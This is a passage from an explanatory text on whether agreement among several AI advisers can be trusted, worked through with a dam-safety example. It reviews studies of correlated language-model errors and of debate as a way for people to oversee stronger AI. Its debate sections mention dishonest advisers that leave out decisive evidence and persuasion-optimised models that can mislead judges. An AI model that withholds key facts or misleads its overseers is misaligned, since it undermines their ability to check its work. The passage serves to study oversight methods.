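Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by deliberately different methods, for instance in different languages or with different ways of testing. An input that is hard for people using method A may be easier for people using method B, so each method has its own θ:

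P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. When it is negative, two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The same could be true of AI teachers with different strengths. Suppose half of a plan's important features are electrical and half are hydraulic. One teacher leaves out 2% of the electrical features and 18% of the hydraulic ones, and another does the opposite. Each leaves out 10% overall, so if their omissions were independent, both would leave out the same 1% of features. Because their strengths differ, this overlap is only 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.36%. For two teachers with the same strengths, it would be 1.64%.

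Such a good match is probably rare. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report that Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from the 1986 experiment, and that another experiment gave a negative one only in a rather contrived case in which researchers had planted the errors. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. But they still expect two different methods to do better than one method used twice, provided both are equally reliable, because different methods are unlikely to have exactly the same difficulties.

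Using different methods can lose its benefit if one is much less reliable than the others. Keeping people apart can also make some mistakes harder to catch. Airbus used separately written software in some of its aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing was concerned that it would restrict communication between the software engineers and the system engineers, which helps them catch mistakes in the requirements.

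### Estimating what nobody found

The official may also want to know how much none of the teachers mentioned. Biologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the fish in a second catch have marks. Software engineers use this method, *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a program or document.

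Suppose two AI teachers separately list the risk factors in a plan. One lists n₁, the other lists n₂, and m appear on both lists. If the second teacher is as likely to find risks the first teacher missed as risks the first teacher found, the share of the first list that it also finds, m/n₁, should be close to the share of all N risks that it finds, n₂/N. This gives the estimate

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

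If two lists contain 8 and 6 risks, with 4 in common, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. The lists contain 10 different risks between them, so about 2 are on neither list. If all 6 risks on the shorter list are also on the longer one, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 6 = 8, and nothing appears to be missing.

With numbers this small, one match can change the estimate a lot. If the lists had only 3 risks in common, the estimate would be 16 risks, 5 of them unnamed. The official would also have to decide what counts as a match. "Power failure" and "loss of gate control" could be the same risk or two different ones.

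A more serious problem is that complete overlap can mean either that the lists are complete or that both teachers found the same easy risks. Suppose a plan has 20 risks, and each teacher has an 80% chance of listing each of the 10 easy ones and a 10% chance of listing each of the 10 hard ones. On average, each teacher will list 9 risks, and 6.5 will be on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 12.5 risks. Together, the two lists name 11.5, so only about one risk seems to be missing, when the true number is 8.5.

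The cause is the same variance as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. If p is the average chance that a teacher lists a risk, and Var is the variance of that chance across risks, the estimate comes out at about

N × p² / (p² + Var).

The formula is therefore right only if all the risks are equally easy to find. If the teachers had no chance of finding the 10 hard risks, it would give 10, the number of easy ones.

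Teachers with different strengths cause the opposite error. An electrical specialist and a hydraulic specialist might find most of the risks between them, but few of the same ones, which makes the estimate too high. If they find none of the same risks, the formula divides by zero. So the official should use different specialists to find risks, but she shouldn't use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many remain.

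Tests on real software inspections support the worry about false reassurance. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found that the estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. A later study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation*, found that no version of the method was accurate enough when there were too few inspectors. It recommends a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others, together with a formula called the jackknife. In its simplest form, the jackknife adds

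f × (k − 1) / k

to the number of defects found, where k is the number of inspectors and f is the number of defects that only one of them found. If four teachers named 10 risks between them, and 4 of the risks came from only one teacher, the estimate would be 10 + 4 × 3/4 = 13.

Even with better formulas, the results can be far off. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* warns that estimates can be extremely high or low, and that a user may not be able to tell which ones to trust. If an official is deciding about a dam, an estimate that is too high leads to some unnecessary searching, while one that is too low could lead her to stop before anyone has thought of the power supply. She can keep looking because an estimate is high, but she shouldn't stop because it is zero.

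### Teachers who simplify the same plan

The programmers and inspectors in these studies were trying to get everything right, whereas a teacher who simplifies a plan has to leave something out. The experiments therefore didn't show that AI teachers will tend to drop the same features. There is still good reason to expect it, because a feature that is hard to explain takes up space in every teacher's lesson, which gives them all the same incentive to drop it.

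The shared power supply is a good example. A teacher can describe each gate's own faults in a line, but to explain why the supply matters, it also has to explain why you can't just multiply the gates' risks together. With only a page, several teachers could separately decide that this was too much for a beginner.

In the extreme case, all the teachers make the same choice about every feature. This would happen in Ham and colleagues' model if the teachers had the same information, the same length limit and the same table of mistake costs, and one lesson was clearly best. The chance θ that a teacher leaves out a given feature is then either 0 or 1. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the average of θ² equals the average of θ, so the chance that two teachers both leave out a feature is the same as the chance that one does. The official would learn nothing from their agreement about whether the lesson was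 complete.

Real teachers will usually differ a little, and the official can benefit from this if she doesn't count votes. A majority vote works for a program's output because the system has to pick one answer. For omissions it is a poor rule, because the feature she needs may be the one that most of the teachers dropped. Suppose each teacher has a 60% chance of leaving out the power supply, and they make this choice separately:

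| Teachers consulted | Chance that most leave it out | Chance that all leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 22% |
| 5 | 68% | 8% |
| 9 | 73% | 1% |

If she ignores anything that only a minority of teachers mention, consulting more teachers makes her more likely to miss the power supply. If she looks into everything that any teacher mentions, she is almost certain to hear about it by consulting nine. She will also get more false leads, but she only has to check them, not believe them.

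This works less well for the hardest features. If each teacher has a 95% chance of leaving out the power supply, all nine will leave it out 63% of the time. The official would do better to change the teachers' task than to add more teachers. She could ask one to explain only the electrical equipment, so it has plenty of room to mention the power supply, and ask another to explain how similar dams have failed. This follows Littlewood and Miller's advice to use different methods, although nobody has shown that different instructions would make AI teachers' omissions different enough.

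New instructions won't help if none of the teachers has seen the wiring plans. Knight and Leveson believed that none of the shared faults they found came from the specification, because other researchers had already used it and corrected its errors. The official can't assume her file on the reservoirs is as reliable, so at least one teacher needs information from another source, such as the engineers who maintain the gates.

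Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure how far failures depend on each other rather than assume a figure. The authority could do this with old plans whose decisive feature it knows. Suppose it tries two teachers on 50 such plans, and each omits the decisive feature from 10 lessons. If their omissions were independent, both would omit it for about 2 plans. If both omit it for 8, the second teacher would have warned the official about only 2 of the first teacher's 10 omissions. An authority without that many suitable plans may have to rely on measurements of how often AI models make the same mistakes on other tasks.

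## Language models as independent teachers: how often they share an error

Researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, mostly on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. The models share errors far more often than independent judges would, and choosing models from different companies reduces this only a little. The official at the water authority can use these measurements to estimate how strongly agreement between two AI teachers supports a claim. The measurements are less useful if both teachers leave out the power supply, because then neither has made a claim about it.

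### Two models and one false claim

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 openly available language models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Each model separately judged the same claims, which came from five datasets. Some claims compared two numbers, some repeated popular misconceptions, and some described a film review as positive or negative.

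When two models both accept the same false claim, Gorbett and colleagues call it *false agreement*. Its frequency depends on three numbers: p₁ and p₂, the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ, the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. The square root is then about 0.065, and the result depends on ρ as follows:

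| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | Share of the better model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 0% |

False agreement can't exceed 5% in this example, because the better model accepts only 5% of false claims. Even a correlation of 0.26 makes false agreement more than four times as common as it would be if the models' errors were independent.

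Gorbett and colleagues obtained each model's verdict on a claim in two ways. They asked the model whether the claim was true and measured the probability it gave to "Yes". They also used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity. The models were biased towards "Yes", so the researchers adjusted for this before comparing the two methods. On average, two models' answers both classified the same false claim as true 13.3% of the time, and two probes did so 9.1% of the time.

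The probes did better than the answers almost entirely because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated (0.28 against 0.25). When two probes judged the same false claims, they disagreed on only about two-fifths of the better one's mistakes.

### Models from different families

Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

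This can happen because correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement. The rest, in the formula, is the product of the two error rates, which goes up if the second model is less accurate. Two of the five families had only one model each, both fairly inaccurate, and those models could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, mixing families lowered false agreement by about one percentage point with the first type of probe and not at all with the second.

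Individual pairs differed much more than this, with false agreement ranging from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair and the dataset. The official would therefore do better to choose two teachers with a measured rate of shared errors on similar material than two with different brand names.

### When both models contradict themselves

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, and the official doesn't know that. Gorbett and colleagues partly get around this by pairing each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one is true. For example, one claim says that 61 is less than 72 and the other that it is greater. Even without checking the arithmetic, we know that a model that accepts both is wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

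The share of pairs on which this happens is the *consistency floor*. False agreement can't be lower than the floor but can be higher. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In six of those pairs, they both accept the true claim as well, so the floor is 6%. In the other four, they both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and look exactly like those of two models that are right.

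Gorbett and colleagues call these cases *shared flips* and prove that nobody can count them from the verdicts alone. If the other claim in a pair were the true one, two correct models would both be wrong, even though their answers would be the same.

After the adjustment for saying yes too readily, the floor accounted for 30–78% of the false agreement in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but the floor was only 2–11%. The method also becomes less useful as models become more consistent, because a model can be wrong without contradicting itself. The paired claims must also contradict each other, because if both are true, two models that accept both have made no mistake.

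The official could use this check on her teachers by asking each one, in separate sessions, to judge "A single failure could stop both gates" and "No single failure could stop both gates". A teacher that accepts both is unreliable on the question that matters most to her. But the check won't catch two teachers that wrongly believe the gates are independent, because they will reject the first statement and accept the second, as they should at a safe site.

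### Ranking the claims that both accept

Gorbett and colleagues also trained detectors to find false claims among claims that two probes had both accepted. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a false claim above a true one, so guessing would score 0.5. With the first type of probe, the detectors averaged 0.82 on datasets they had trained on and 0.64 on new ones.

On a dataset of simple factual statements, reviewing the 10% of claims the detector ranked most suspicious found 78% of the false agreements. With the detector trained on the other four datasets instead, reviewing the same share found 38%. In 67 of 428 tests on new datasets, the detector did worse than guessing.

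A simpler method needed no examples of false agreement. It ranked the claims by how close the less certain probe had come to rejecting them, and scored 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the type of probe. This looks like the better choice for a new kind of plan, where the official has no labelled examples. She could first check the claims that either teacher was least sure about, although to use this exact method she would need the developers to give her access to the models' internal activity.

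### Better models make more similar mistakes

Much larger collections of models show the same overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

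Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to share more errors. Even after accounting for this, more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Shared errors also distort one model's assessment of another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it made the same ones. An official who asks a second AI to check the first one's lesson could likewise get a favorable report because both AIs made the same mistake.

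Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. If they actually match on 91%, they have half of the possible agreement beyond chance:

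(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model preferred and how strongly. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made mistakes that were more alike. Goel and colleagues don't know what causes this trend, but the difficulty of the questions explained little of it.

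### Nine judges and about two votes

The models in those two studies are now old, but research from 2026 found the same problem in newer ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

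Kohli worked out how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model, at 71.8%. If the models had voted independently, the majority should have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of these apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but on two other sets of sentence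 pairs, the best model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated how much error remains however many models someone adds. Suppose every model is right with probability α, and a hidden factor that affects them all makes their errors correlated. Even the best way of combining their answers can't bring the error rate below

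Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √r),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine whether each model errs. (This r isn't the same as ρ, which measures the correlation between the errors themselves.) If each model is right 80% of the time and r is 0.5, the limit is about 12%. If r is 0.25, it is just under 5%.

Results from an October 2026 benchmark of legal questions seem more encouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, and a vote among all 15 scored 84.3%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly.

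That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because fifteen people guessing at random among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. The chance that all of them miss is 0.75¹⁵, or about 1.3%. A right answer among the others helps only someone who can recognize it, which the official can often do by having someone inspect the gates.

Consulting more models also helps little when they all lack the information they need. Two of the ten hardest questions were about a 2014 resolution whose text the researchers had not given to the models. None of the 15 models answered the first correctly, and only one answered the second correctly. Similarly, 15 AI teachers without the wiring plans would be little better than one.

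### Where a second model helps

A second model finds some of the errors the first one missed. In the best of three runs in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two different models each did one review and together found 85 of 150 known errors, missing the other 65. Two reviews by the same model found at most 64. Across the three runs, mixed pairs found 45–57% of the errors and same-model pairs found 30–43%.

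The benefit depends on the task and the models. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five models that reviewed computer code found largely the same bugs, and on 19 of 150 samples none of them found anything. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), three models that reviewed scientific papers differed more. All three commented on only about 32% of the paragraphs that at least one of them flagged. Human reviewers mostly flagged different paragraphs from the models, so the official might learn more by asking an engineer than by asking a fourth model.

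Teachers that list different hazards may still share blind spots. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) compared hazard analyses of three hardware systems by models from five companies. Thoroughness varied more than threefold between models, but each model's thoroughness usually changed little when the researchers repeated the analyses. If two teachers differ only in thoroughness, adding the less thorough one may contribute nothing new.

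It may be possible to choose a better group of models without knowing the right answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They compressed the replies in pairs using ordinary data-compression software, which saves more space when two texts share patterns. They then adjusted for length and for which characters the texts used, to measure how differently two models construct their replies.

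Pairs of models that differed more on this measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Under majority vote, groups of five chosen using the measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The number of correct answers rose only slightly, so some of those wrong answers became cases with no majority. Differences in what the replies meant didn't predict fewer shared errors after the researchers accounted for differences in how the models constructed the replies.

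### An omission leaves no answer to compare

The studies of false agreement don't measure how often teachers share an omission. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, each model had to judge every claim. If two lessons never mention the power supply, they contain no claims about it, so there is no shared answer to count and no opposite claim to test. The review experiments come closer, since missing an error is a kind of omission, but there the error was in the text the reviewer was given.

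The formula would still work if p₁ and p₂ were the shares of decisive features that each teacher leaves out. In the earlier example of 50 old plans, each teacher left the decisive feature out of 10 lessons, and both left it out for 8 of the plans, so the correlation is (0.16 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.75. But this calculation works only for old plans, where someone already knows which feature was decisive.

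The official also can't assume that omissions are as correlated across teachers as false claims are. Both kinds of error could have a common cause, such as a fact that rarely appears in any model's training data. But a tight length limit could make teachers leave out a feature that each would have judged correctly if asked.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, came closest to measuring a shared omission. They collected 1,094 questions on which reliable sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910, and tested whether 32 models and model settings gave every documented answer from memory. The best model gave a complete answer to 52.4% of the questions. On most of the rest, it gave one answer and left out the other.

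If someone could pick the best of the 32 replies to each question, they would have a complete reply to 81.2% of the questions. For the remaining 206 questions, every model gave an incomplete reply. The models may not all have left out the same thing, since two incomplete replies could still cover both answers between them.

Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents in a large collection of web pages supported each answer. Replies tended to be more complete when the less common answer appeared in more documents. The counts are only indirect evidence, because the researchers didn't have the models' actual training data. They do suggest that models from different companies could omit the same fact because the web seldom mentions it, and the wiring of two particular floodgates is probably not on the web at all.

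### Turning omissions into claims

The official can get comparable answers by asking every teacher about every feature that any of them named. She first has each teacher write its lesson and list the features the plan's safety might depend on. She then combines the lists, turns each feature into a claim, and has all the teachers judge all the claims in separate sessions, without telling them which teacher suggested each feature.

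Suppose three teachers all list the gate motors, but the first adds silt, the second adds storm forecasts, and the third adds the power supply. The official now has four features to ask about. For the power supply, she might ask the teachers to judge the claim "A failure of the power supply could stop both gates". The first two teachers, who never mentioned the supply, now have to answer "true", "false" or "I can't tell from these documents". Any answer other than a well-supported "false" gives her a reason to inspect the site.

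This takes advantage of the fact that language models are relatively good at judging candidates one at a time. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, models had to find every word in a short list that met a simple rule. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored between 0.60 and 0.77 when they judged each word separately, with larger models doing better. They scored between 0.26 and 0.48 when they had to write out the complete set in one go, even though they could see all the candidates.

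Marking an omission also makes it easier to detect. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models could tell what had been removed from a document. The models did poorly, but they improved substantially when a placeholder marked each omission. A form with a line for each feature in the combined list would similarly mark what a lesson leaves out.

Once the official has a specific claim about the power supply, she can apply the research on false agreement. If the teachers all say that a power failure couldn't stop both gates, they may all be wrong, and the correlations in those studies give her a rough idea of how often that happens. She can also test the opposite claim and look for contradictions.

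If no teacher mentions the supply, it never becomes a claim. Suppose each of two teachers has a 60% chance of leaving it out. Both will leave it out 36% of the time if their omissions are independent, and about 42% of the time if the correlation between their omissions is 0.26. When omissions are this common, making the teachers less alike helps only a little, so the official needs claims from another source.

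Accident reports from other dams and the lesson's arithmetic can supply some of the claims for the teachers to judge. The most systematic source would be the maintenance department's list of equipment. For each item, every teacher could judge the claim "If this fails, neither gate will open". If the list covers equipment outside the gates, the teachers would then be asked about the power supply even if all of them had ignored it.

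Longer lists produce more false alarms. If two teachers each wrongly flag 5% of the harmless items among 200 pieces of equipment, the official would have between 10 and 20 false alarms to investigate, depending on how much the teachers' mistakes overlap. That is manageable for a dam, but for a plan with thousands of parts, the official would need a way to decide which claims to check first.

### What disagreement and agreement justify

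If one teacher accepts a claim and another rejects it, at least one of them is wrong, and the official has good reason to check. The disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, and a vote among more teachers wouldn't settle it. If one teacher mentions a feature that another leaves out, they haven't contradicted each other, so she should first ask the second teacher about it.

Agreement is evidence too, but its strength depends on how often the teachers err together. Suppose one site in five is dangerous because it has a single fault that could stop both gates. Two teachers each say that a particular site has no such fault. They are always right about safe sites, but they miss the fault at 10% and 5% of dangerous ones, the error rates from the first example. If their errors are independent, their agreement lowers the chance that the site is dangerous from 20% to about 0.1%. If their errors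 have a correlation of 0.26, it lowers the chance to 0.5%. The better teacher's answer alone would lower it to 1.2%, so adding the second teacher cuts the remaining risk by about half at that correlation, compared with nine-tenths if the errors were independent.

These figures use average error rates, and a shared power supply may be harder than average to recognize. If each teacher had a 60% chance of missing it, with the same correlation, their agreement would lower the chance of a dangerous site only from 20% to about 10%. The official doesn't know how hard this fault is to recognize. She has even less reason to be reassured if she never asked the two teachers about a shared fault and they just didn't mention one.

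### Making the teachers' errors less alike

The official can look for teachers that learned from different data. Choosing teachers from different model families is an easy first step, but Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest that it won't help much on its own. If the authority can test several pairs on old plans, it should choose the pair in which both teachers miss the same decisive feature least often.

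Different methods have stronger evidence behind them, at least in software. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model turn ordinary descriptions of programming tasks into precise logical specifications. One task was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, and to return −1 if there is no such position. The most common specification, produced in 8 of 30 attempts, left out a condition, so a program could return −1 even when such a position existed. Only five attempts were correct, so a vote would have chosen the specification with the omission.

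Dai and colleagues then had the model write each specification in two formal languages, which they designed so that the model couldn't reuse the structure of one version in the other. They accepted a specification only if software proved that the two versions meant the same thing. This removed the omission in the example. On two sets of tasks, the share of accepted specifications that were correct was 12.0% and 42.9% higher than with the best alternative method. Using two different languages wasn't enough on its own, because the same mistake could still appear in both.

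The official can't ask for lessons in formal logic, but she could have one teacher start from the equipment and work out what each failure would do, and another start from a flooded town and work backwards to possible causes. The second teacher has to look for what could keep both gates shut. Nobody has tested this approach yet. She could also reward the second teacher for finding faults in the first one's lesson.

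The teachers should finish their lessons before they see each other's. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested groups of small models on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Averaging the separate answers of thirty copies of the same model typically gave an error only 1.7% smaller than a single copy's. If the copies had shared no bias, averaging would have removed about three-quarters of the error. Groups of five different models with similar accuracy did somewhat better than groups of copies, but no mixed group beat the best model.

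When the copies saw each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds, the spread of their answers fell by 93%, but their shared error stayed the same. If an official let her teachers confer, they would move towards agreement without becoming much more accurate, and she could lose the disagreement that would have led her to inspect the gates. She should save their first answers if she wants them to discuss the plan.

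When the file itself is incomplete, only different evidence can help. One teacher could work from the planning documents, another from the maintenance logs, and a third from interviews with the gate operators. The teachers may then disagree only because they have read different things, but their disagreement is still useful. If the planning documents describe two separate gates and the maintenance logs record one electrician resetting one breaker for both, the official has found that the gates share a power supply.

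## Debate: giving a second AI a reason to name the omission

When the official at the water authority compares lessons from several AI teachers, she relies on one of them happening to mention the power supply. None of them gains anything by finding what another left out. In a *debate*, a second AI argues against the plan and gets a higher reward if she rejects the plan, so it has a reason to search the lesson for gaps.

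Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Each debater tries to win, so the method works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023), a debater's score was log₂ p, where p was the final probability the judge gave to that debater's answer. Suppose a rival AI argues for refusing the reservoir schedule. If the official ends up thinking there is a 10% chance that she should refuse, the rival scores about −3.3. If it tells her about the power supply and she raises the probability to 80%, it scores about −0.3, so naming the omission improves its score by three points. An independent teacher that knew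 about the supply would get no extra reward for noticing that another lesson had left it out.

An official with only one AI teacher has no such help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares a person in this position to the judge in a *consultancy*, where a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge can only ask it questions. Researchers often use consultancy as the baseline for testing debate.

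### A story the judge couldn't read

The experiment by Michael and colleagues resembles the official's problem because the judge couldn't see the text that settled the question. The researchers gave the judge hard reading-comprehension questions about science fiction stories, each with one right answer and one wrong one. The debaters, who had the story, could write 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of them quoted from it. The software marked real quotations so that the judge could trust them. The judge could question both debaters and end the debate after any round, but each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score.

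A single adviser had twice as much space per turn and argued for the wrong answer half the time. Most of the 19 participants were students from New York University's debate team. The researchers also tried GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with AI debaters and both human and AI judges. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

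| Experiment | Judges | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | AI models | 54% | 76% |

In 2023, GPT-4 was poor at finding useful quotations and, as an adviser, bad at defending wrong answers. This probably explains why debate didn't help there.

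Judges were right more often with human debaters than with a human adviser, even though they saw less of the story (3.5% against 5.8%). An adviser can quote a lot of a text and leave out the one line that matters, but an opposing debater who knew that line would have quoted it. In 52% of the mistakes judges made with a human adviser, the adviser was dishonest and the judge had failed to get the key evidence from them.

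Khan and colleagues made their AI models more persuasive, partly by generating up to 16 arguments and picking the one most likely to convince a judge. As the models became more persuasive, judges became less accurate when a single model advised them but more accurate when two models debated. If this holds for newer models, the official is more likely to be misled by one very capable adviser than by two who oppose each other.

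Conditions in these experiments favored debate more than they would in the reservoir case. A real adviser might be right far more than half the time, which would improve consultancy's results. In the experiments, both debaters also had access to the whole story, and the judge could trust the quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without trustworthy quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was correct.

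### Debates about real claims

People who judge a real plan often start with an opinion about it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 34 people who accepted mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, both before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but fell slightly from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

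Debate ended 15 points ahead of the single adviser among people with mainstream views and about 5 points ahead among sceptics, though the smaller gap could be due to chance. When the single adviser argued against someone's correct initial answer, that person kept it only 49% of the time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic passenger flight. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over a pair of statements, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words each. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group with a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

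The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its rise may be unlucky first guesses evening out. The groups finished only 9 points apart, and with 507 people split across five versions of the experiment, chance could produce a gap of that size. Still, the direction of the difference agrees with the earlier studies.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The AI judges had probably seen most of the facts in training, so the debates gave them little new information and could still mislead them. Debate is more likely to help the official, since she has never heard of the shared power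 supply. But if the authority used a small, cheap model to judge the debates and save her time, the judgments might be worse than with no debate.

### A critic or a second adviser?

These experiments compare two debaters with one adviser, so some of the benefit might come just from hearing a second AI. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, checked this on programming problems. A weaker model judged whether a stronger model's answer was correct. The judge was scored from 0 to 1, with equal weight given to recognizing right and wrong answers.

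A Qwen judge scored 0.69 with one adviser defending its own answer, 0.72 with two advisers that worked independently, and 0.83 with one adviser and a critic that had examined the adviser's answer. The difference between the first two scores could be chance. Simpler instructions for the judge halved the critic's advantage, to 7 points. For a weaker pair of models, a second adviser lowered the judge's score, and a critic made no difference.

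Critics helped in three of the five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tried. The last two columns show how often the judge had worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, single adviser | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
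| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the reservoir example, where a rival's warning is useful mainly because someone can check it.

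Where critics did help, they mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers, the kind of mistake the official most needs to avoid. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. The official should probably still let the teacher reply. Unlike Elasky and colleagues' judges, those in the story experiment couldn't see the whole problem, and a quarter of their mistakes in debates involved stopping after one round.

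### The reservoir debate, with and without the wiring plans

Suppose the official sets up a debate, and the rival has read the wiring plans. The teacher says both gates will fail together only once in 10,000 years. The rival answers that both run off the same power supply, and quotes the line in the plans that shows it. The teacher points out that the supply fails only once in 200 years, half as often as either gate. The rival agrees, but adds that neither gate opens without power, so the town will flood about once in 200 years. The official still can't follow the schedule hour by hour, but she doesn't need to, because she can check the rival's claim by looking up that line or having someone switch off the power.

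Now suppose neither AI has the wiring plans. The rival objects that storms may get heavier, that the 1% failure rate comes from gates at other dams, and that 20 years of records is a short time. These are fair points, and the teacher has a fair answer to each. The official approves the plan, and she is more confident in it than before the debate because the teacher has answered the rival's objections.

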